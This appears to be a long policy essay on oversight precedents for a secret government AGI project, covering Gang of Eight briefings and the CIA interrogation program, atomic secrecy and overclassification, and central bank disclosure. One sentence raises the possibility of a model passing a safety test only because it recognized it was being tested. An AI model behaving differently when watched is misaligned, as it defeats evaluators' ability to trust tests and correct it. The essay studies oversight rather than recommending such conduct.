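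Congress had defined the purpose of the commission's weapons work only loosely. In 1946 it authorized the commission to make atomic weapons with the president's consent, when the only ones that existed were bombs like those used on Japan. Truman relied on that authority when he said that work on the hydrogen bomb would "continue". Lilienthal had suggested the word, possibly to protect the commission from the charge that it had neglected the weapon, but it also made a new decision sound as if it had already been made.

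## The Gang of Eight and the CIA interrogation program

The eight congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight are a much weaker check on a president than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was. A president who wanted to hide an AGI project might tell only these eight, since Congress has accepted this arrangement for covert actions for more than 40 years. The president could then claim that they had consented on everyone else's behalf. The CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects after September 11, 2001 is a good test of that claim because a Senate committee later compared what legislators had been told with the CIA's own records.

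### Findings and notice

A covert action is an operation meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first make a finding, a written determination that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written version may follow within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the operation. It may not authorize anything that breaks the law or, apart from the emergency rule, anything that has already happened.

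The president must normally report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins. If he decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests make it essential to limit access, he may report only to the Gang of Eight, the top Democrat and the top Republican in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. He may also tell nobody in Congress beforehand, but he must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* records that President George H. W. Bush expected to notify them within a few days, but claimed a constitutional right to take longer.

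Congress created the eight-member exception in 1980, after President Carter had not told the committees about an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh suggested telling a few members in such cases "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The sponsors expected the eight to decide when to inform their committees, under procedures that the committees would write. As of 2013, the Congressional Research Service could find no such procedures in the committees' rules.

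In 2009 the House committee tried to take away the president's power to limit notice, and the Obama administration threatened a veto. Congress settled for smaller changes the next year. The president must now give written reasons for telling only the Gang of Eight. Within 180 days he must either give the full committees access or tell the eight why he still can't. He can renew the restriction repeatedly. The other committee members must at least receive a general description of the finding.

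The covert action rules might not cover building an AGI. Training a model in the United States would not in itself be an attempt to influence conditions abroad, though secretly using the model to disable another country's power grid probably would be. Other reporting rules would apply to a Pentagon or intelligence program, but a president could build the system without signing a covert action finding.

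### What the eight can do

Members of the Gang of Eight can object in a meeting or by letter, and they can take complaints to the president. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led his party on the House committee, said he had done this at least once and got a policy changed. He called it "nuts" for colleagues to claim they could do nothing. An administration would have to think carefully before going ahead if all eight were opposed.

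The eight also have some influence over funding. The CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year, and an agency may not spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funding. The eight could urge the committees not to refill the reserve fund, but to explain why, they would have to tell the committees about the operation, and by then the CIA might have spent the money.

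The eight have no veto, and Senator Howard Baker made sure that the 1980 law said so. In practice they have also had little help. In 2006 Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to President George W. Bush to complain that members at restricted briefings on a surveillance program could not take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss the issues with committee colleagues.

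### Who heard about the interrogations

The CIA began detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects in secret prisons in 2002, and held at least 119 people. It subjected some of them to what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Senator Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate in 2014 that until September 2006 the CIA had briefed no committee members on the program except the chairman and vice chairman.

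According to a list the CIA gave Congress in 2009, it briefed the leaders of the House intelligence committee, Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, on September 4, 2002, and their Senate counterparts, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, later that month. Interrogators had already waterboarded their first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. The list indicated that the CIA had described the techniques in use, but Pelosi said the briefers had told her the agency was not waterboarding anyone, and voters had no good way to tell who was right.

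In February 2003 Harman wrote to the CIA's general counsel, urging the agency not to destroy videotapes of the interrogations. Senator Jay Rockefeller became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee that year. His statement in the committee's *Additional Views* says that the CIA rejected his requests for more information and sometimes kept him from consulting his lawyer or other staff. He concluded that he was "part of a box checking exercise" that would let the administration say it had briefed Congress. In 2005 the CIA refused to give him more than 100 documents that its own inspector general had cited.

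The CIA was more forthcoming when it wanted to influence legislation. In the autumn of 2005 Congress was negotiating the Detainee Treatment Act, which would ban cruel treatment of prisoners. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that the CIA, directed by the vice president's office, tried to influence the talks by briefing selected Republican senators who were not on the committee. The CIA had still not briefed most of the committee's own members. Some CIA officials feared that a proposed independent commission on detainees would discover the interrogation tapes. The Senate rejected the commission on November 8, and the agency destroyed the tapes the next day.

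Goss, by then the CIA's director, spoke to the full Senate committee about detention in March 2006. He did not list the techniques or say where the prisons were. According to Rockefeller, the committee learned about the program the day Bush announced it to the public that September.

Officials have disagreed about which notice rules applied to the program. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Dennis Blair, later the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the program was not a covert action and so should never have been subject to Gang of Eight limits. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described it differently. In the program's first years, the CIA briefed mainly the two leaders of each intelligence committee, known in Washington as the Gang of Four, rather than the full Gang of Eight. The covert action law does not provide for notifying only those four.

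### The Senate study and its critics

Once the whole committee knew about the program, it could investigate. Rockefeller became chairman in 2007 and, with the Republican vice chairman, Kit Bond, won access for staff and lawyers. The committee began its full study in 2009. Its staff read more than six million pages of records and wrote a classified report of about 6,700 pages. The committee published a long summary of the report in December 2014.

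The study found that the interrogations were "far worse than the CIA represented" (quoted by KEYT) and that the techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information. The Los Angeles Times' *Torture report* (2014) describes an appendix that lists false statements in Hayden's testimony to the committee. In March 2006 CIA briefers told the committee's staff that the agency kept questioning separate from coercive measures, but according to its records, interrogators combined the two. Senator Angus King, an independent, concluded that the CIA had misled the committee about almost every aspect of the program. He wrote that if members can't rely on the answers they get, "the entire oversight function is compromised".

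The CIA accepted some of the findings and rejected others. In its official response in 2013, the agency denied that it had systematically misled Congress but admitted that some of its statements had been inaccurate, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents. CIA director John Brennan stressed in 2014 that the Justice Department had judged the techniques lawful at the time and that the Bush administration had authorized them. Many former intelligence officials said that the program had produced information that helped weaken al-Qaeda's leadership.

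Six of the committee's seven Republicans also dissented, writing that they had "no doubt" the program had saved lives. The Republicans had not taken part in the study. They quoted Brennan's earlier description of the study as a "prosecutor's brief", according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). Senator Susan Collins, a Republican who condemned torture, thought the one-sided process would make people doubt the results. The staff didn't interview CIA officials because a criminal investigation had put some of them in legal jeopardy, but they did use interviews by the agency's inspector general.

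These are reasonable criticisms, but they mainly concern whether the interrogations worked. The two sides disagree less about the accuracy of the briefings. Senator Mark Udall writes that Stephen Preston, the CIA's general counsel, acknowledged that the agency had given the committee "inaccurate information" and that its efforts to inform Congress "fell well short" of current standards. The CIA also admitted that it had never properly evaluated the techniques, and it now says that nobody can know whether other methods would have produced the same intelligence. Even if the program saved lives, the CIA had presented a guess to legislators as fact.

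### Iran and Venezuela

Recent notice to the eight has varied from one operation to the next. On June 21, 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*, a CNN report by Ferris and Rimmer, found that House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate majority leader John Thune, both Republicans, knew beforehand. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, got a call just under an hour before the attack, but the caller didn't name the country. The White House tried to call Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, but did not reach him until afterward. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, also heard only after the attack. Himes said he learned of it on Twitter.

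According to Schumer's office, none of the eight had advance notice when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the raid could go ahead only if conditions were right on a given night, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the White House also feared leaks. Senator Chris Coons objected that the military had rehearsed the operation for months. Rubio briefed the eight two days after the raid, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack*.

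The eight got much more warning before the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Rubio briefed them for an hour on the Tuesday before the strikes, then called them shortly before the attack and reached seven (Michigan Public, 2026). Warner still objected that the president had not asked Congress for authorization. Two days later he told reporters that Congress had been "totally irrelevant, because we've not used our power", according to NOTUS.

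Party seems to have mattered in June 2025, although the White House described its calls as bipartisan. Before the two later operations, it treated leaders of both parties alike. It is hard to conclude more from three cases, except that the president decided each time how much to tell the leaders. The covert action law left him free to do so because it does not apply to traditional military activities or to operations that the government means to acknowledge. The administration also described the Venezuela raid as law enforcement, which the law generally exempts too. Notifying the Gang of Eight before such operations is a custom that presidents have not always followed.

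### Three conditions for consenting on someone's behalf

People often let others consent for them, as when a patient facing surgery asks her sister to make medical decisions while she is unconscious. The sister's consent counts for the patient only if the doctors tell her honestly what they plan to do and stop if she says no. The sister should also have to answer to the patient afterward. Delegated consent to a secret program likewise requires delegates who are informed, able to refuse and accountable to the people they represent.

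The Gang of Eight get some information, but most of it comes from officials who want the program to go ahead. Without notes, staff or outside advice, members can hardly check it. The interrogation briefings concerned acts that any adult could understand, and legislators still came away with a false picture. A senator briefed on an AGI project would have to judge, perhaps alone, whether a model had passed a safety test because it was safe or because it had recognized that it was being tested.

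Members of the Gang of Eight have almost no power to refuse. Cutting off funds takes time and requires telling other members of Congress. Schumer couldn't have objected sensibly in June 2025 because he didn't know which country the United States was about to attack.

All eight members are elected, so in principle they answer to voters. In 2026 they come from six states, so voters in the other 44 can't remove any of them. Party leaders also answer to the colleagues who chose them, and those colleagues represent the whole country. But neither voters nor colleagues can judge how a member handled a secret if they don't know she was told it.

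A briefing can also make members share the blame for a program they don't control. Axios' *Trump administration briefed lawmakers before Israeli strikes* (2025) notes that briefings follow protocol but also help the White House guard against second-guessing from Congress. If the program later causes a scandal, members have a reason to understate what they were told, and officials have a reason to overstate it.

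### Why a president might tell only a few

There is a good case for small briefings when an operation is short and lives depend on surprise. Each extra person who knows about a raid adds some risk of a leak, and a president may not have time to gather two committees. Few voters would want officials to debate a hostage rescue with all 535 legislators first. The eight are experienced politicians from both parties, and they can call the president directly. As Bayh saw, the likely alternative is that nobody in Congress knows.

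The argument for briefing only the Gang of Eight gets weaker as an operation goes on. The CIA used its harsh techniques for about five years, long enough to brief both intelligence committees and answer their questions. Fear of leaks didn't restrain the agency either, according to Senator Ron Wyden, who writes that CIA officials gave reporters information, some of it inaccurate, while refusing requests from Congress. An AGI project would also last for years. A president could reasonably delay telling the full committees about a single secret use of the system, but that wouldn't justify excluding them from the decision to build it.

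Wyden also distinguishes between secret operations and secret law. Americans didn't expect George Washington to publish his plans for the Battle of Yorktown, he writes, but they do expect to know what the law allows. The interrogation program relied on Justice Department opinions that the public couldn't read. Similarly, Congress could pass a public statute limiting an AGI project, and government lawyers could secretly interpret it in a way that removes the limits. If the project had to publish such interpretations, many more outsiders than the Gang of Eight could notice this, and rivals would learn nothing about the model weights.

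### The four questions

Outsiders knew that the CIA carried out covert actions and that a president might tell only eight legislators about them, but they had no fair warning of secret prisons until journalists reported on them. At first, most members of the intelligence committees knew no more than outsiders did. The 2010 rules would now give those members a general description of a covert action, so they would at least know to ask about it.

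Nobody outside the executive branch could refuse. Harman and Rockefeller both raised concerns in 2003, and the program continued.

Bush disclosed the program after about four years, when the government could still end it but could not undo what interrogators had done to the prisoners. Obama banned the techniques in January 2009. In her foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's study, Feinstein warned that a later president could reverse the ban "with the stroke of a pen". In 2015 Congress limited the CIA by law to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual.

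Congress had not set the program's purpose beforehand. In September 2001 it authorized force against those responsible for the 9/11 attacks, without mentioning secret prisons or waterboarding. According to Feinstein, the covert action authorities that Bush approved that month did not provide for coercive interrogation either.

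## Atomic secrecy after 1946 and the growth of classification

The CIA's interrogation program relied on powers that a few officials interpreted in private. Designers of an AGI project might hope to do better with a public law that specifies what is secret and leaves everything else open. Congress passed such a law for the atomic bomb in 1946, and its history helps show whether officials keep a secrecy rule to its stated purpose.

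### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covers data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material inside them, and on using that material to generate power. Information in this category is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists until the government decides that publishing it would be safe.

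Ordinary classification starts with an official's decision and covers only information that the government owns or controls. Restricted Data needs no such decision, and the Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for private work. On a literal reading, a physicist who designed a bomb on her own, without seeing any government document, would have produced Restricted Data. It is unclear whether the First Amendment would let the government stop her from sharing the design. Restricted Data also has no end date, whereas ordinary classification normally expires. Because these rules are set by statute, a president cannot change them by executive order.

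Anyone can read the definition in the act, as Thompson's second-order publicity would require, but citizens still can't see how officials apply it.

### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 people with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of them because he thought it contained nothing that the official declassification guide still protected.

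The new commission disagreed. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes a declassification officer who wrote in February 1947 that the report would have "a very poor effect on the public" and could lead to "a devastating lawsuit". The advisory committee, which President Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate such experiments, concluded that the commission was trying to avoid a lawsuit and publicity, not to protect the country from foreign powers.

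On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood issued a general instruction to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such work as Secret. Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) notes that officials had claimed for decades that they kept the tests secret only to protect national security.

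A rule meant to protect patients then gave the commission another reason to hide experiments that had wronged them. In 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that experiments offer some hope of benefiting the patient and that doctors document the patient's consent. The commission used the same conditions to decide which earlier secret experiments it could reveal. The 17 injections that doctors had given before Wilson's letters met neither condition, so they had to stay secret.

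Public relations and insurance staff also reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. In 1948 the insurance branch remarked that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. The committee could not fully establish the officials' motives, but some may have believed that bad publicity itself endangered national security. Such a belief would be more worrying than a cynical cover-up, because a sincere official could apply the same reasoning to almost any embarrassing fact.

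Some of the secrecy was justified, as the committee accepted, and not all the research was secret. When news reports about the experiments shocked Americans in 1993, some people objected that researchers had openly published such work in medical journals. In 1955 the commission's medical advisers reported that less than 5 percent of its medical program was classified. But the public could not get the main report on the plutonium injections until 1971, although its data had shaped plutonium safety procedures for years.

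Other facts came out after December 1993, when the Energy Department, which had inherited the commission's secrets, announced the largest declassification in its history, according to an account on the Federation of American Scientists website. In late 1993 congressional investigators knew of 13 secret, deliberate government releases of radiation into the environment, and further searches found many more. There were smaller manipulations too. The government letter *Publication of Book on Medical Effects of Irradiation of Marshallese* proposes delaying a book about Pacific islanders exposed to fallout until after a series of nuclear tests. An admiral had advised the delay when officials asked him whether the book would harm world opinion of the tests.

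In its final report in October 1995, the committee judged that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the physical effects of the radiation (AIP, *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995).

### Bethe's article

The commission also used secrecy against a critic of its weapons. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, had been reluctant to have a public debate about the hydrogen bomb. After Truman announced the program, Bethe wrote an article for the April 1950 issue of *Scientific American* urging Americans to reconsider it. The commission saw a draft and sent a telegram barring publication after the magazine had printed some copies.

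According to a history in Scientific American, editor Gerard Piel asked which passages were dangerous, and the commission replied that any details could compromise national security. It eventually let the magazine print the article after some "ritual deletions". Donald Miller, one of Piel's partners, suggested burning the 3,000 finished copies, and the security officers agreed. Piel then told *The New York Times*, hoping that publicity would protect him from accusations of disloyalty, and the paper put the story on its front page. MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* describes a government raid on the magazine's offices instead of an agreement to burn the copies.

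Piel said that the deleted passages included information already in print, and Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) described them as ostensibly unclassified. The commission had also ordered its own scientists not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the bomb. This had some logic, because when someone who has worked on weapons repeats a published guess, foreign readers learn that the guess is probably right. But nobody outside the commission could judge whether the deletions protected anything, because the commission wouldn't explain them.

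In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, another magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never held a security clearance. A judge blocked publication, but the government abandoned the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Today in Civil Liberties History notes that Morland thought his article explained only the concept, not the engineering details needed to build a bomb. No higher court ever decided whether the born-secret rule can bind a private citizen.

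### Counting the secrets

The atomic cases don't show how often officials misuse ordinary classification. In 1997 a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that a culture of secrecy had taken hold across the executive branch. It recommended that Congress write the classification rules into law and require officials to show a need for each secret. Lauren Harper writes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) that Congress largely ignored the advice.

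Several insiders have estimated how much the government overclassifies, meaning that it classifies information unnecessarily, at too high a level, or for too long. Rodney McDaniel, who was executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought only about 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House hearing that perhaps half of classified information didn't need to be secret. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said the same of three-quarters of the classified material he had read. All three were guessing from experience, and Kean had seen only the files relevant to one investigation.

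By 2006, agencies had removed thousands of historical records from the open shelves of the National Archives and reclassified them. That year, the Information Security Oversight Office audited a sample and found that about a quarter clearly should have stayed public and another 12 percent were doubtful. These figures don't measure the error rate for new secrets, because the audited records had already been open to the public.

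The oversight office used to publish the number of classification decisions each year, and it counted 23.4 million in fiscal 2008. Almost all were derivative decisions, in which an employee copies or summarizes classified information in a new document and carries over its marking. By 2014 there were 77.5 million derivative decisions (Price 2015, *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*). Much of that growth probably came from a new rule that agencies should count emails and other electronic documents. In 2017, the last year with figures, agencies reported 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, or about 840 derivative decisions for each original. Harper writes that the office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. Nobody can now say whether the government creates more secrets each year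 than it did in 2008.

The Information Security Oversight Office still inspects a few agencies. According to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents they checked. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which has no bearing on whether the contents deserved secrecy. Inspectors also reviewed nine of the guides employees use to decide what to classify and found eight deficient. Three either lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the person using the guide.

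The office can't reliably say what the system costs either. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office doesn't know whether they spent so much less in 2023 or just kept their accounts differently.

### Why officials hide too much

An official who releases a damaging secret may lose a clearance or a job, or go to prison. The executive order on classification lets agencies punish people who knowingly or negligently classify too much, but they rarely do. An official in doubt is therefore safer choosing secrecy, even though the order requires the opposite.

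Derivative classification then repeats the mistake, because an analyst who summarizes a wrongly classified report normally has to keep its marking, and so does anyone who uses the summary. Employees can challenge a marking but have little to gain from doing so. At one agency, the oversight office's inspectors found that none of the employees they interviewed knew the agency had a classification guide.

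Moynihan thought that government agencies hoard secrets as assets and share them only in exchange for other secrets. He drew on Max Weber, who had argued that bureaucracies use secrecy to protect themselves from criticism. The managers of an AGI project could similarly protect their budget by deciding which officials learned about a failed safety test.

Goitein (2016) argues in *The New Era of Secret Law* that officials are more likely to abuse their power when they know the public can't hold them to account, and that legislators do less rigorous oversight when their constituents aren't watching. Her subject is mainly secret law, but the Atomic Energy Commission also hid some of its rules. It said publicly that it kept secrets only for national security, while its internal instructions also allowed secrecy because of public relations or lawsuits.

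### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The best argument for leaning toward secrecy is that the government can release a document later but can't take back one it has published. The Smyth Report, for instance, helped the Soviet bomb program. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports similar fears about Bill Pulte, one of President Trump's officials. A former official warned that someone careless enough could declassify a lot, at the risk of ruining cyber tools, harming foreign relationships and getting people killed.

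The permanent harm that disclosure can do is a convincing reason to protect bomb designs and model weights. It is a much weaker reason to hide evidence that a government is hurting people, because hiding that evidence can also do permanent harm. Patients who didn't know that doctors had injected them with plutonium couldn't ask for medical follow-up or sue. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* found that agencies had often failed to keep the records that exposed people would later need to learn about their health risks. Too much secrecy can also make real secrets less safe. In an August 2025 letter to Trump, the director of the oversight office listed overclassification among the problems that erode public trust and endanger national security.

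### Reforms and their results

In 1951 President Truman ordered agencies to classify information only to protect national security. Twenty years later, officials were reportedly still citing bad publicity as a reason to hide details of the plutonium injections. President Nixon set up a committee in 1972 to oversee classification, and President Carter replaced it with the Information Security Oversight Office in 1978. The office inspects agencies and reports to the president, but it inspected only five in fiscal 2024.

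Later reformers tried to reduce the number of officials who could create new secrets. That number was 2,362 in 2011, then the lowest on record, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). By 2024 it was 1,661. The reduction may have made original classification decisions more careful, but it did not stop everyone else with a clearance from copying old markings. The National Security Council began a wider review of the rules in 2022 but had published no new policy by the end of fiscal 2024.

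Appeals against classification have worked better. The panel that hears them has released at least part of the disputed material in most cases it has decided, although people probably appeal the weakest classifications first. The Energy Department also released a great deal during its openness campaign, because a cabinet secretary wanted it to.

Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2000, but the board can only advise. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board was still asking for the release of records from the commission on the September 11 attacks, including a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies had told the president about al-Qaeda. The board is also studying trials of AI tools that could speed up the review of old documents. Harper wants stronger incentives, including fines for the leaders of agencies that habitually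 overclassify and awards for employees who successfully challenge a marking. Harper would also require each agency to spend an amount equal to a tenth of its classification costs on declassification.

### Findings about AI dangers

Some AI safety test results would help an attacker, but many, like the radiation reports, would mainly tell the public that a system could harm them. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that publishing the government's classified cyber benchmark could show adversaries which attacks it can't detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. She also cites news that, within days of the order, the administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian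 testing center, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

Officials in an AGI project could hide a failed safety test without lying to anyone. They might honestly believe that the news would reduce public support for the project, causing the United States to lose the race and damaging national security. The current executive order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but the officials who want to hide the test would also decide whether that was their reason.

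Congress could create an AI version of Restricted Data, since ordinary classification doesn't cover weights that a company develops with its own money. But without a careful definition, a university researcher who found a dangerous flaw in a model might not be allowed to tell anyone. A well-drafted statute would keep weights and training methods secret but not accidents, injuries or failed safety tests, and would let officials delay the release of details that an attacker could use.

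The commission's treatment of the medical reports suggests that a narrow definition alone wouldn't be enough. Friedell saw nothing in the plutonium report that the rules still protected, but the commission kept it secret anyway. Someone outside the project, such as a judge or an inspector who reported to Congress, would need access to what officials were withholding and the power to publish a summary.

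### The four questions

Outsiders knew from the 1946 act that the government kept atomic information secret. Officials also hid medical research to avoid lawsuits, but outsiders didn't know this because the instruction to hide it was secret too.

Almost nobody outside the executive branch could refuse the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions to keep information secret. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the right to ask for the medical reports, but it had to know they existed to do so. Piel could embarrass the commission only after accepting its deletions.

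The main report on the plutonium injections became available to the public 24 years after the last injection, much too late for the patients. Disclosure still allowed later governments to change the secrecy rules and the safeguards for research on people.

Congress stated the purpose of atomic secrecy in advance, and more precisely than it did for the Manhattan Project or the CIA's interrogations. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to protect "the common defense and security", but for years outsiders could not tell that the commission was also using secrecy to protect itself.

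## Central banks: independent, partly secret and accepted

Congress has set an end date for some secrets of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which it did not do for atomic secrets. If an American bank borrows from the Fed this month, the public will learn the bank's name in about two years. The Fed's unelected leaders also set short-term interest rates. Most politicians have accepted this arrangement for decades, so anyone who wants experts insulated from politics to run a partly secret AGI project could reasonably cite central banks as a precedent.

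### Why politicians give up interest rates

When a central bank cuts interest rates, borrowing gets cheaper, people spend more and firms hire. Prices also rise faster, but usually later. A government facing an election therefore has a reason to cut rates now and deal with inflation after the vote. It can promise not to, but firms and workers know the temptation returns before every election. They raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

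Politicians can escape this by handing the decision to officials who don't run for office and whose reputations depend on stable prices. If those officials are trusted, people stop raising prices in anticipation of inflation, and lenders accept lower interest because they need less protection against it. As an example of the temptation, President Trump has repeatedly demanded that the Fed cut rates, partly to make the government's own borrowing cheaper, according to AP's *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means* (2026).

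In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared wealthy countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth. Critics replied that independence might not be the cause. Where voters or banks strongly dislike inflation, politicians may create an independent central bank, but they would probably have kept inflation low without one.

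By 2017 Summers had doubts of his own, arguing that the main problem had become too little inflation, so governments had less need to bind themselves, and that central banks were now making choices about credit and government finance that normally belong to elected politicians. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, answered that politicians would have struggled to keep interest rates low after the 2008 crisis because savers, who vote in large numbers, disliked them. Inflation has since returned, which weakens Summers's first point but not his second.

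### Tucker's conditions

Tucker doesn't think good results are enough to justify independence. Voters can remove a failing government without losing faith in democracy, but they can't vote out a central banker. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he sets conditions that a legislature should meet before it insulates officials from politics.

Expertise alone doesn't justify giving a decision to independent officials. As Tucker writes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. The scientists who advised Truman on the hydrogen bomb had a similar role, except that the public couldn't read their advice. Tucker would delegate a decision only if the public broadly agrees on its purpose, politicians would have trouble keeping a promise to pursue it, and the officials wouldn't have to make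 large choices about values or about who gains and loses. Financial stability could qualify because hardly anyone wants more banking crises, but voters are too divided over environmental policy for it to qualify.

The legislature must then choose, after public debate, a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. Members of the independent body should each have one vote, publish the principles they will follow, and explain enough for legislators to decide whether to keep, change or abolish the arrangement. If an emergency requires powers the body doesn't have, elected politicians should grant them temporarily. Tucker also wants officials to consult politicians before using their legal powers in ways no legislator had imagined.

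Central banks don't fully meet these conditions. Congress told the Fed to pursue stable prices and high employment, but the Fed chose its own target of 2 percent inflation. In Britain, the government sets the target. Tucker is more critical of bank supervision, which he calls a "trust us" regime. Its goals are vague, and supervisors insist they can't publish what they know about a particular bank, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails.

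### The Fed's borrowers

During the financial crisis of 2008, the Fed lent to banks and other firms that could no longer borrow elsewhere. Its emergency loans peaked above $1 trillion late that year, according to a government audit quoted by beSpacific, a legal research site. The Fed published the programs, their interest rates and total amounts, but withheld the borrowers' names, the size of each loan and the collateral. It argued that news of a loan could frighten a bank's customers into withdrawing their money, and that banks expecting this might refuse help until it was too late.

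In April and May 2008, Bloomberg News requested the loan records under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued when the Fed refused. In March 2010 a federal appeals court ruled for Bloomberg and rejected the Fed's argument that disclosure would harm the borrowers, as JURIST's *Second Circuit orders Federal Reserve to release lending data to media* (2010) reports.

Congress then settled the matter by law instead of leaving it to the Fed or the courts. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 ordered the Fed to publish details of its crisis loans by December 1 that year, a month after the congressional elections. It also set deadlines for disclosing later loans. According to the Federal Reserve, the public learns about an ordinary loan to a bank roughly two years afterward, and about borrowers from an emergency program one year after the program's authorization ends. Nobody can use the Freedom of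 Information Act to get the records sooner.

Two Fed lawyers defended these delays in HousingWire's *Federal Reserve warns discount window becoming too transparent*, saying that banks won't borrow when they should without some protection. The Fed's inspector general agreed in *No Changes Recommended to Freedom of Information Act Exemption* (2013) that earlier release could do harm, and found that the Fed had not yet used the new exemption to refuse any request. The lawyers and the inspector general were all insiders, but Congress had also heard from critics before it chose the delays.

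Names alone would not have shown whether the Fed ran its programs well, so Dodd-Frank also ordered a one-time audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011) covered how the Fed had chosen contractors and handled conflicts of interest. The auditors counted 103 contracts worth $659.4 million and recommended seven changes, according to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Report on Emergency Actions Taken*. The Congressional Research Service (2014) treats disclosure and oversight as separate matters, since auditors can inspect records that the public can't see.

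Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the Fed must now get the Treasury secretary's approval for an emergency program, and may not design one to rescue a single company. Within seven days of authorizing help, it must give two congressional committees its reasons, the recipients' names and the terms. The Fed's chair can ask in writing to limit the names and amounts to the committees' leaders. This resembles a Gang of Eight briefing, except that the names and amounts become public on a set date, so a committee leader who ignored a scandal would know that voters could eventually see the same list.

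### The Bank of England's hidden loans

Unlike the Fed, which hid only who was borrowing, the Bank of England hid the loans themselves. In September 2007 news leaked that it was supporting Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, and customers lined up to withdraw their savings. A year later two much larger banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), ran short of money. The Bank secretly began lending to HBOS on October 1, 2008, and to RBS on October 7. The loans peaked at £61.5 billion on October 17.

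Ian Plenderleith, a former Bank of England executive, explained how officials concealed the emergency lending to HBOS and RBS in his *Review of the Bank of England’s Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (2012). The Bank provided most of the support as Treasury bills, which the two banks could exchange for cash, and took mortgages and other loans as security. This kind of lending did not appear in the Bank's weekly accounts, and it resembled a public scheme that many banks already used. HBOS and RBS had repaid everything by January 16, 2009, before the end of the Bank's financial year, so the annual report did not have to identify the loans.

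The Treasury had agreed to cover up to £18 billion of possible losses, according to the National Audit Office (2009), which audits government spending for Parliament. By convention, ministers report such a commitment to Parliament or, if it must stay confidential, to the chairs of two committees. Alistair Darling, the finance minister, told neither Parliament nor the chairs. Some members of the committee that set interest rates also didn't know about the loans.

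The Bank considered disclosure in September and October 2009 but thought it was still too risky. It announced the loans on November 24, partly because the National Audit Office, an outside auditor with access to the records and permission to publish, planned to mention them in a report ten days later. Markets hardly reacted.

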